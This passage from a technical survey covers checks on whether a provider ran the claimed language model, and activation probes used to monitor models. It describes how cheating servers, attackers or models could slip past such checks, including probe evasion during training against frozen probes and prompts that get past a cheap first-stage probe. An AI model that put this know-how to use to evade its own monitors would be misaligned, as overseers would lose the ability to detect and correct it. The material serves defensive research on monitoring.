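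2. The verifier replies with a random number. This number selects one output neuron, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
3. The server opens the activation of every neuron on this path, the activations that feed into it, and the weights between them.
4. The verifier recomputes each neuron on the path and accepts only if every value agrees with the committed one.

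For neuron j, the last step checks that aⱼ = φ( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ ), where φ is the network's non-linear function and the sum runs over the neurons that feed into j.

Checking one randomly chosen neuron would be simpler, but Anchuri and colleagues found that discrepancies between models typically appear only in late layers. If the inconsistencies were confined to the last two of 32 equally wide layers, a single check would have only a 1 in 16 chance of falling in those layers. A path passes through every layer and ends at the input, which the verifier knows and the server can't alter.

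Anchuri and colleagues took pairs of models, fed one model's activations into the other's weights, and measured how far the results were from the correct values. The first pair was two small image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. On 176,100 random paths for pictures of dogs, the average difference along a path was never below 0.070. For the basic and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by only about 5 per cent, the average difference grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

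They also tried to construct false traces for Llama-2-7B by optimisation. In about 3.5 million path evaluations, no reconstruction came closer than 0.373 to the correct activations. These figures are indirect evidence, because the verifier compares a neuron's committed value with the value recomputed from other committed values, whereas the experiments compared recomputed values with those of the correct model. A real verifier would also have to tolerate rounding differences that arise in honest computation, and Anchuri and colleagues do not establish how much an attacker could exploit that tolerance when the model uses low-precision numbers.

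The method is much faster than zkLLM, a cryptographic system that proves every step of the computation. The figures are for Llama-2-7B.

| | Path check | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the server to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Time to verify | 12.4 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Size of the proof | about 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |

In exchange, the path check gives a weaker guarantee. The formal argument covers only a server that runs a different model and commits to that model's real activations. This includes some safety-relevant cases, such as a provider that secretly replaces a model with a version stripped of its safety training. A server that can commit to any values may confine its changes to a single neuron. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a random path then has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change. Anchuri and colleagues describe full protection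 for language models as an open problem.

The order of the steps is also essential. Cryptographers often avoid the live exchange by deriving the random number from the commitment. If this protocol did the same, a server could try slightly different traces until one led to a harmless path. If the check caught a false trace 99 per cent of the time, the server would need about 100 attempts on average, which would take about half a second at 5.8 milliseconds per commitment. Anchuri and colleagues have no secure version of the protocol without the exchange.

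A random projection handles the single altered neuron better because it mixes all the entries. Freivalds' check (1977) uses such a projection to test a matrix product. Suppose a server reports Y as the product of a weight matrix W and a matrix X of activations. The verifier draws a random vector r and compares r·Y with (r·W)·X. For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let X be the single column (1, 1), so the correct product is (3, 7). If the server reports (3, 8) and the verifier draws r = (2, 5), then r·Y is 46 but (r·W)·X is 41. The check would miss this error only if the second entry of r were zero. For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix and a thousand tokens, the check takes about 25 million multiplications, compared with 16.8 billion for the product itself.

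*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system for proving randomly chosen parts of a language model's computation, includes this check as a separate diagnostic. It notes that the error bound applies to a fixed incorrect product, so the server must commit to Y before the verifier draws r. The verifier also needs the weights or an authenticated way to read them. A developer auditing its own model has the weights, but an outside customer usually doesn't.

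Commitments could also remove the blind spot from activation logs for at least some tokens. A server could send the root for each conversation and keep the activations for a day. The auditor would then pick tokens at random, ask for their complete activations and compare them with a replay. Opening one activation in every thousand would take about 8 bytes per token on average, as much as a short fingerprint. The server would have to store about 8 megabytes per layer for a thousand-token conversation until the check was over.

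### How repeated checks add up

If each check detects a fault with probability p, at least one of m independent checks detects it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. The table gives the number of checks needed.

| Chance per check | For 50% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,096 | 2,839 | 12,270 | 18,861 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The checks can be spread over many answers if the provider cheats on all of them. At millions of queries a day, they would then detect even the single altered neuron fairly soon. If the provider alters only one answer in a hundred, the figures in the first row grow a hundredfold, and 95 per cent detection takes more than a million checks.

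Repeating checks across many answers is a poor defence when one answer could do serious harm. All the checks must then apply to that answer, and 12,270 paths at 3.4 megabytes each could take up to 42 gigabytes. The argument that frequent cheating eventually gets caught also assumes that the provider cares about being caught. A company with a reputation to protect may care, but an intruder or a misaligned model may not.

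The verifier should also conceal which answers it will check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits with every answer to its logits (the scores from which it picks each token). An auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals its identity only after receiving the answer and the commitment. If the provider degraded one answer in ten and every audit of a degraded answer exposed it, 29 audits would catch the provider with 95 per cent probability. *VeriLLM* likewise waits until all parties have posted their commitments, then uses a verifiable random source to choose which positions within the computation to check.

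### Secrets with a limited life

A secret that changes periodically protects less well than a challenge drawn after the commitment, because the secret already exists while the provider prepares its answers. It therefore has to stay hidden from the provider until it expires.

The *SVIP* fingerprints described earlier depend on such a secret. A small trained network checks whether the fingerprint correctly predicts a label computed from the text. In a simpler version without a secret, vectors that didn't come from the model's computation passed the check in 99.90 per cent of 10,000 tests on Llama-2-13B. The secret prevents this by making the correct label unpredictable.

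Anchuri and colleagues point out that a provider can collect evidence about the secret by posing as a user, so security depends on changing the secret in time. The scheme also requires extra training for each model and a trusted intermediary to distribute the secrets. As with a fixed sketch, how long a secret stays safe depends on how much each query reveals, but for a trained network this has to be estimated from experiments rather than derived from a theorem.

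### Whether a refitted probe is fresh

A probe's weights come from labelled examples, so retraining it with a new random seed may change them very little. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has only one best solution for a given set of activations and labels. Every training run that reaches this solution produces the same direction, and anyone with the data can compute that direction in advance.

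*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) retrained published jailbreak-detection probes on the same 90 examples and compared the old and new directions. For Qwen3-8B, their cosine similarity was 1.00. Refitting was still useful for other models. With newer software, the published probe for a Mistral model stopped only 12 per cent of 40 attacks instead of the reported 82 per cent, while a refitted probe stopped 80 per cent.

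Training probes on different data gives more variety. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on different samples of 500 examples each and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between them. It treats this as evidence that the probes learned substantially different boundaries, but 0.25 is far above the 0.016 typical of unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions. If every pair had a similarity of exactly 0.25, the average of ten known probes would have a similarity of 0.44 with an eleventh, so someone who had learned the first ten would know a good deal about the next.

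Low similarity between two probes' weights also doesn't guarantee different verdicts. Suppose activations vary by about 100 units along one axis and 1 unit along another. The probes (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.97) have a similarity of about 0.25, but their scores have a correlation above 0.99 because nearly all the variation lies along the first axis. A developer who wants independent probes should therefore compare both their weights and their errors on real activations.

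Accurate probes for the same property may have to resemble one another. If the noise in the activations is equally strong in every direction, one direction separates the two classes best relative to that noise, and a probe in any other direction achieves a fraction of that separation equal to its cosine with the best direction. Two probes that each achieve a fraction c must have a cosine similarity of at least 2c² − 1, which is 0.62 for c = 0.9. If c is about 0.71, they can be at right angles, but each loses 29 per cent of the separation. Several unrelated probes can therefore detect a property with a very strong signal, while only one may work for a property that is barely detectable.

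Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that small models have a lot of room to carry the same information outside the direction a probe reads. Researchers often remove a probe's direction from a model's activations to see whether the model needs the information the probe reads. Jiang did this and then trained a new probe on what was left. The models had four layers with 128-dimensional activations and solved simple tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In one model, the original probe's accuracy was 98.7 per cent and the new probe's was 98.8 per cent. Across all tasks and models, 58 of 60 runs stayed within two percentage points of their original accuracy.

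A refitted probe can succeed where the old one fails because the activation holds the same information more than once. Jiang gives the example of an activation h = (y, y). A probe that reads the first entry fails once that entry is set to zero, but a refitted probe can read the second. In sketching terms, the second entry was already in the old probe's blind spot.

Jiang then removed one direction after another, refitting the probe each time, until no linear probe did better than chance. On the odd-or-even task, this took 66 directions on average in one type of model, and only 23 in one run of another type. On a task about nested brackets, probes still beat chance after 100 of the 128 dimensions were removed. In larger models with 768 dimensions, removing 256 directions reduced probes to chance in only 4 of 16 runs.

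A probe that stops responding is therefore weak evidence that the information has disappeared, and refitting the probe is an easy way to check. Redundancy also suggests a way to add real randomness to probing. A developer could train 20 probes, each on activations with the earlier probes' directions removed, and pick one at random after the text to be checked is fixed. A model that had adapted to five of them would still face an unfamiliar probe three times out of four. However, later probes would be less accurate, and anyone with the training data could reconstruct all of them.

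In Jiang's experiments, the experimenter chose which directions to remove, and the models did nothing to hide information. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the model changed in response to a probe. When the probe was frozen, the activations crossed its boundary early in training. Probes that were updated continuously, or trained from scratch after every step, tracked the changes, rotating by up to about 90 degrees. Both methods worked about equally well, so the benefit came from using current activations, not from a new random start.

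Jiang's method also removes only what a linear probe can read. In one run of the odd-or-even task, linear probes fell to chance but the model still solved the task, so it may have kept the answer in a non-linear form that refitting a linear probe wouldn't find. Refitting also depends on correct labels for the model's current behaviour. If the people or programs labelling the model's outputs start to mistake harmful ones for harmless, the new probe will learn to ignore them. A fresh random projection needs no labels, but like every check based on replay, it can't detect a deceptive model that runs correctly.

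## Monitors and models built to be robust

A system that has kept only a sketch of its data can't switch to a new matrix. Researchers had long conjectured that when a stream can both increase and decrease a vector's entries, withstanding adaptive inputs takes about as much memory as storing the whole vector. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) disproved this with an algorithm that starts new sketches while the data are still arriving, then gradually works out what those sketches missed.

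### Starting new sketches mid-stream

Suppose an algorithm has a sketch with matrix A and starts a second one, with matrix B, partway through the stream. Let z be the vector at that moment and q the sum of all changes since then, so the current vector is x = z + q. The old sketch provides Az and Ax, but the new one provides only Bq because it started after the changes that produced z.

The squared length of x is ‖z‖² + ‖q‖² + 2z·q. The old sketch could estimate the whole sum from Ax, but every answer published this way would reveal something about A, so the algorithm relies on the old sketch as little as possible. It takes ‖z‖² from the old sketch once and estimates ‖q‖² from the new one. The new sketch can't supply the third term, which also depends on z. If z and q are nearly at right angles, as unrelated vectors in many dimensions usually are, the third term is negligible. If it is large,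 q must point partly along z or partly away from it, so the error reveals something about z. The algorithm therefore maintains a guess v at z, which starts at zero, and uses the estimate

‖x‖² ≈ ‖z − v‖² + ‖v + q‖².

This leaves out only the term 2(z − v)·(v + q). A component called the corrector compares the result with an estimate it computes from Ax. If the two differ too much, the algorithm publishes the corrector's estimate, and a second component, the learner, moves v closer to z by adding or subtracting a multiple of v + q.

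For example, let z = (3, 1, 2, 0) and q = (1, 1, 0, 0). The true squared length of x = (4, 2, 2, 0) is 24, but with v = 0 the estimate is 14 + 2 = 16. After the corrector detects the shortfall, the learner could set v = 2q = (2, 2, 0, 0). The estimate is then 6 + 18 = 24, and the squared distance from v to z has fallen from 14 to 6. The algorithm never has to store v, because v is a combination of earlier values of q and the algorithm can compute Av and Bv from sketches it already has.

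The actual algorithm takes smaller steps because it can only estimate lengths. In the simplified setting that Gribelyuk and colleagues analyse first, each correction reduces the squared distance between v and z by at least a fraction ε², where ε is the permitted error. If ε = 0.1 and squared lengths stay below 4 billion, about 2,200 corrections are enough, however long the stream is. The algorithm needs new numbers from the old matrix only when it makes a correction, which limits how much an attacker can learn about the matrix.

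The new sketch still has to estimate ‖v + q‖² after every update. This is the original problem over a shorter stretch of the stream, so the algorithm applies the same method recursively, with newer sketches, until each stretch is a single update. The sketches form a tree, and each one has to withstand only a limited number of adaptive queries.

In the first version, a correction at one level forced the levels below it to restart, and memory grew as 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. In November 2026, a follow-up by Gribelyuk and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε², which is what a sketch needs even for inputs fixed in advance. They noticed that the learner's step turns v + q into (1 + λ)(v + q), where λ is the step size, so the levels below can keep what they have learned and multiply it all by a known number.

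The other improvement was to give each sketch the responder with memory described earlier. The responder treats the rows as a sample, gives each row a weight, and answers with a weighted average. A second block of rows checks the answers. When the two blocks disagree, the responder adjusts their weights to bring their predictions closer. The proof shows that some nearly equal weighting would have answered all the queries correctly. Corrections move the weights towards that weighting, which limits the number of corrections. Checking also reveals a little about the second block, so a third block checks the second, and so on. The number of blocks grows only with log(1/ε), and each block takes part in about a quarter as many corrections as the one before.

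None of this produces a fixed sketch that can answer unlimited queries about separate inputs. The streaming algorithm works because each new sketch receives every change made after it starts. If people submit separate vectors and the responder sees each only as Ax, it has nothing to feed into a new sketch, and the quadratic bound applies.

Activation fingerprints are in this second situation, because each token has its own activation and the verifier receives only a projection of it. A live monitor could treat the step from one activation to the next as 4,096 updates and run the streaming algorithm on them. But it would have to read every entry, and could then compute the length directly. The algorithm is useful for systems that can read all the data but can't store them, a problem that rarely arises in monitoring a language model.

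### Limiting how often each element takes part

The sketch can also stay fixed if the queries meet certain conditions. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer, 2025) proves this for a sketch that estimates how many different elements a set contains. The sketch gives every possible element a random priority between 0 and 1 and stores the k elements of the set with the lowest priorities. These stored priorities tend to be lower for larger sets. If the highest stored priority is τ, the usual estimate is (k − 1)/τ, which is 99,000 for k = 100 and τ = 0.001.

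An attacker can break this sketch by learning which elements have low priorities and leaving them out of a later set, which then looks smaller than it is. This takes about k queries against the usual estimator, and about k² queries are enough to defeat any responder. Those attacks use the same elements repeatedly, so Cohen and colleagues apply differential privacy to each element separately. Their responder counts the stored priorities below a threshold, adds noise to the count, and raises the threshold until the count is large enough. With a permitted error of α, it can answer a number of queries exponential in k, provided that no element appears in more than about α⁴k² of the sketches.

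A second version tracks these appearances and ignores an element once it reaches the limit. Its answers stay accurate as long as ignored elements make up at most a fraction α/4 of the sketch. Cohen and colleagues simulated it with sets of 5,000 elements drawn from a million. When all elements were equally popular, the guarantee covered more than 100 times as many queries as the older analysis. When a few elements were far more popular than the rest, it covered 12 to 40 times as many.

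This approach doesn't work for lengths. Cohen and colleagues note that the known quadratic attacks on the AMS sketch work even if no two inputs share a non-zero entry. Its condition would also be hard to meet in a language model, where nearly every entry of an activation is non-zero for every token. The approach is better suited to statistics about a monitor's users, such as the number of different accounts that triggered an alarm.

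### When the adversary sees everything

All these guarantees assume that the adversary sees only the answers. A white-box adversary also sees the algorithm's memory and random choices. Woodruff and Zhou present a proof that estimating lengths accurately against such an adversary requires memory proportional to d. The proof also covers non-linear algorithms, including ones that keep starting new sketches.

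The proof turns the algorithm into a way for two people, Alice and Bob, to compare two lists. Each has a list of d bits, half of them ones, and they know the lists are either identical or differ in at least a tenth of the positions. Alice runs the algorithm on her list u and sends its memory to Bob, who continues the run on his list v and reads off the estimate of ‖u + v‖². The true value is 2d if the lists are identical and at most 1.9d otherwise, so an accurate estimate tells Bob which case holds.

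A white-box adversary could have picked v after seeing the memory. So if the algorithm is robust, some choice of Alice's random bits must work for every possible v, and she can find it by trying them all, since her computing time is unlimited in this argument. Bob can fix his random bits in a similar way, though this causes errors on some inputs. Alice and Bob then no longer need randomness, and without it this comparison is known to require a message whose length is proportional to d. Because the message is the algorithm's memory, the memory must be that large too.

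The argument depends on the adversary seeing nearly everything. If b random bits stay hidden, the bound falls to about d/2ᵇ. With d = 4096, hiding 12 bits reduces the bound to about 1, which makes it meaningless.

Limits on the adversary's computing power also help, though mostly with other tasks. The usual assumption is that the short integer solution problem is hard. Given a random integer matrix A, the adversary has to find a short, non-zero integer vector z such that every entry of Az is divisible by a given number. Such vectors exist if A is wide enough, but no known algorithm finds them in a reasonable time for suitably large matrices. A sketch that uses this kind of arithmetic still has a blind spot, but under this assumption the adversary can't find a short vector in it, even knowing A.

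Under this assumption, a sketch of zero is reliable evidence that the vector is zero. One algorithm uses this to estimate the number of non-zero entries. It divides the vector into blocks, sketches each block with the same matrix, and counts the sketches that aren't zero. For a million entries in 1,000 blocks of 1,000, a count of 300 means that between 300 and 300,000 entries are non-zero. Another algorithm checks whether a vector has at most s non-zero entries and, if so, recovers it exactly, using only slightly more memory than it takes to store s entries.

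Cryptography recovers a much weaker guarantee for lengths. Woodruff and Zhou give an approximation factor of M√(d/k) for a sketch with k rows and whole-number entries of size at most M. With d = 4096, k = 32 and M = 127, the factor is about 1,400. Thirty-two rows would also be far too few to make the underlying problem hard.

An auditor could use such a sketch to check whether two activations are identical. But even an honest provider's hardware changes most entries slightly, so the test would reject honest providers unless the replay reproduced every bit. If the replay did reproduce every bit, an ordinary hash would also reveal any change.

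A training process that uses a linear probe's gradients is a white-box adversary, because the gradient is w itself. The same is true for a non-linear probe, whose gradient varies between activations but is computed exactly at every training step. Cryptography can't prevent this, because it makes vectors in the blind spot hard to find, while training only has to lower the score and the gradient gives a direction that does so. A probe without a usable gradient wouldn't work for this kind of training. A developer who wants to train against a probe therefore has to update the probe as the model changes.

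### Training a model against its probes

Some researchers oppose all training of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has called training against interpretability tools the "most forbidden technique", because a model may learn to evade the tools developers need to check it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes experiments from September 2026 that tested this concern. Researchers at ETH Zurich and two institutes in Tübingen trained models to be less harmful or more honest, with probe scores as the only signal of the desired behaviour.

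Their probes compute a score z(h) = w·φ(h) + b for each token and flag the token if the score is positive. In the linear version, φ(h) is the activation h. In the non-linear version, φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), where E is a matrix, e is a vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers used either one probe or 16 at the same layer. With 16, a token counts as harmful if any probe flags it, so an activation passes only if all 16 scores are zero or below.

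For harmfulness, they started from two models that comply with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. At each step, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The training loss for each token and probe was

max(0, 1 + z(h)),

so the pressure stopped once every score was below −1. A second term penalised changes in how the model responds to ordinary instructions.

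After each step, the researchers either left the probes unchanged or refitted them on the same 1,500 labelled texts, using activations from the current version of the model. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how much an answer helps with a harmful request. They measured general ability as the average score on three standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

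With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted in the same direction, so both groups ended up on the safe side of the old boundary. The two groups were still as easy to tell apart as before, but the old boundary no longer separated them. Using 16 non-linear probes didn't prevent this.

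With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially while general ability stayed close to its original level. The 16 non-linear probes reduced harmfulness more than a single linear probe did. The number of non-linear probes seems to matter little, since using between 1 and 64 gave similar results on Mistral. Compared with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, training against probes gave a better balance of safety and ability when examples were scarce, and about the same balance with 5,000 pairs.

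At the selected stage of training, the models explicitly refused in at most 1 per cent of responses. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. The loss penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't specify a good answer, so any output that avoids the penalty satisfies it.

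The results for honesty were cleaner. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty at 16 layers. They tested it on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes when asked plainly. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. The answers stayed coherent, and general ability didn't decline. With only 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the results show a clear improvement but don't establish which of the three versions is best.

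After the models had been trained, the researchers trained linear probes from scratch to test whether the models could still be monitored. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Model the new probe reads | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Trained against one updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
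| Trained against 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

New probes also worked on the models trained against frozen probes, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90. Those models had evaded the frozen probes' decision boundaries without removing the information from their activations. On three other kinds of data, training changed the new probes' AUROC by at most 0.06. One of these was MASK itself, where a new probe reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

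These results count against the claim that training on a probe always destroys the ability to monitor a model. However, the new probes were tested on labelled texts, most of which came from existing datasets or were written by the original model. A high score on this test shows that the trained model still represents harmfulness when it processes such texts, but a probe might still miss a new way of causing harm that the trained model found. In another harmless answer, which turned the request into a dessert recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it was responding at least partly to the topic.

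Unlike the old probes, the new ones follow the activations when these move. But they learn from the same kinds of labelled examples, so refitting won't add coverage of any type of harm those examples leave out. The 16 non-linear probes also share a fixed matrix E and vector e, so they all miss any change that leaves φ(h) the same, however often the researchers refit them.

The training was also brief: for harmfulness, it lasted 50 steps, or 800 answers in total, far fewer than in commercial training. The researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do. They also tested the trained models with standard jailbreaks. Harmfulness stayed low with the 16 non-linear probes, but none of the attacks was adapted to the probes.

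### A cheap probe followed by a stronger classifier

Developers can also combine monitors without changing the model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Anthropic, 2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied a pipeline in which a low-compute monitor scores every prompt and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that had succeeded against a Claude model in earlier red-teaming.

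The best probe for this purpose scores every token and keeps a moving average, in which the current token's score and the previous average count equally. The probe's verdict depends on the highest average. On its own, it performed about as well as a separate language-model classifier that uses 2 per cent as much compute as the main model. An alternative, retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier, roughly matched a separate classifier that uses 25 per cent as much compute as the main model.

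The pipeline's average compute for a harmless prompt is the probe's compute plus the strong classifier's compute multiplied by the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. Cunningham and colleagues use an illustrative figure of 0.1 per cent of the strong classifier's compute for the probe. If the probe passes on 5 per cent of harmless prompts, the pipeline uses 5.1 per cent of the compute needed to run the strong classifier on all of them. In their tests, the pipeline cut compute by more than a factor of ten with no significant loss of accuracy.

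The paper measures accuracy as the average detection rate over thresholds with false-positive rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent, on a logarithmic scale. It doesn't give one overall detection rate for the pipeline. The false-positive rates would be lower in ordinary use, since many of the harmless test prompts were deliberately hard cases that sounded harmful.

At some thresholds, the pipeline was slightly more accurate than the strong classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the two stages making different errors. The probe discards many harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have wrongly flagged, but few of the harmful prompts that the classifier would have caught.

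Using monitors with different errors in a pipeline reduces false alarms but not misses. Suppose one monitor misses 5 per cent of harmful prompts and flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, while another misses 10 per cent and flags 1 per cent. Their combined error rates depend on how the developer combines them and whether they err on the same prompts.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Errors | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
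|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors must flag the prompt | independent | 14.5% | 0.1% |
| Both monitors must flag the prompt | overlapping as much as possible | 10% | 1% |
| Either monitor is enough | independent | 0.5% | 10.9% |
| Either monitor is enough | overlapping as much as possible | 5% | 10% |

The pipeline follows the first rule. The strong classifier only runs on prompts that the probe flags, so it can't catch what the probe misses. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could open up new attacks, because a prompt that gets past the probe gets past the whole system. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the pipeline. The prompts they used came from red-teamers who were attacking other models and knew nothing about the probes.

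A developer could reduce this weakness by also sending the strong classifier a random sample of the prompts that pass the probe. A 1 per cent sample would add about 1 per cent of the cost of running the strong classifier on every prompt. If someone found a type of prompt that the probe always missed but the strong classifier always caught, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing them within 100 prompts. Sampling would do little to stop someone who needed only one answer.

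Both stages were also trained on the same synthetic prompts. If those prompts leave out some way of asking for dangerous information, both may miss it, whichever rule the developer uses.

### Probing during the response

A second monitor can instead read the model's activations after it has begun to answer. In June 2026, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* proposed averaging the activations of the first five generated tokens, applying a linear probe and stopping the answer if the score is too high. In November, the paper's author added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported. The monitor therefore has no valid detection or false-alarm rate. The note also applies to the paper's comparison of old and refitted probes described earlier, so the figures of 12 and 80 per cent are no longer evidence that refitting helps.

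The paper's theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on its experiments, concerns defences that check whether an activation at one layer is inside a region typical of harmless text. These defences intervene only if the activation is outside the region, so they can't respond to a harmful input whose activation is inside it. Repeating the check at every generated token doesn't help as long as the activations stay inside the region.

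This is true almost by definition, since a monitor never flags what it classifies as harmless. The argument doesn't establish that such inputs exist for a particular model, or that anyone could find them, and the experiments meant to show this are among the unsupported results. The argument also applies to the proposed solution, a linear probe on the first five tokens, because the probe accepts some region of activations and a harmful answer could begin inside it.

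A later reading may still help, because the model has to compute the content of a harmful answer to give it. The activations may contain evidence at that stage that they lacked at the end of the prompt. In David and colleagues' experiments with typos, moving a probe about 30 tokens later could recover information that a probe at the last token missed, although the extra tokens were a fixed text rather than the model's own answer.

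The two probes can also work side by side, so that either one can stop the answer. Unlike the strong classifier in a pipeline, the second probe then checks everything the first has let through. But the false alarms of both probes add up, and the system has to hold back the first few tokens until the second probe has checked them.

The second probe adds coverage only by detecting harmful requests that the first one misses. Its overall detection rate doesn't measure this, because a probe that catches 95 per cent of all harmful requests could still miss every one of the 5 per cent that got past the first.
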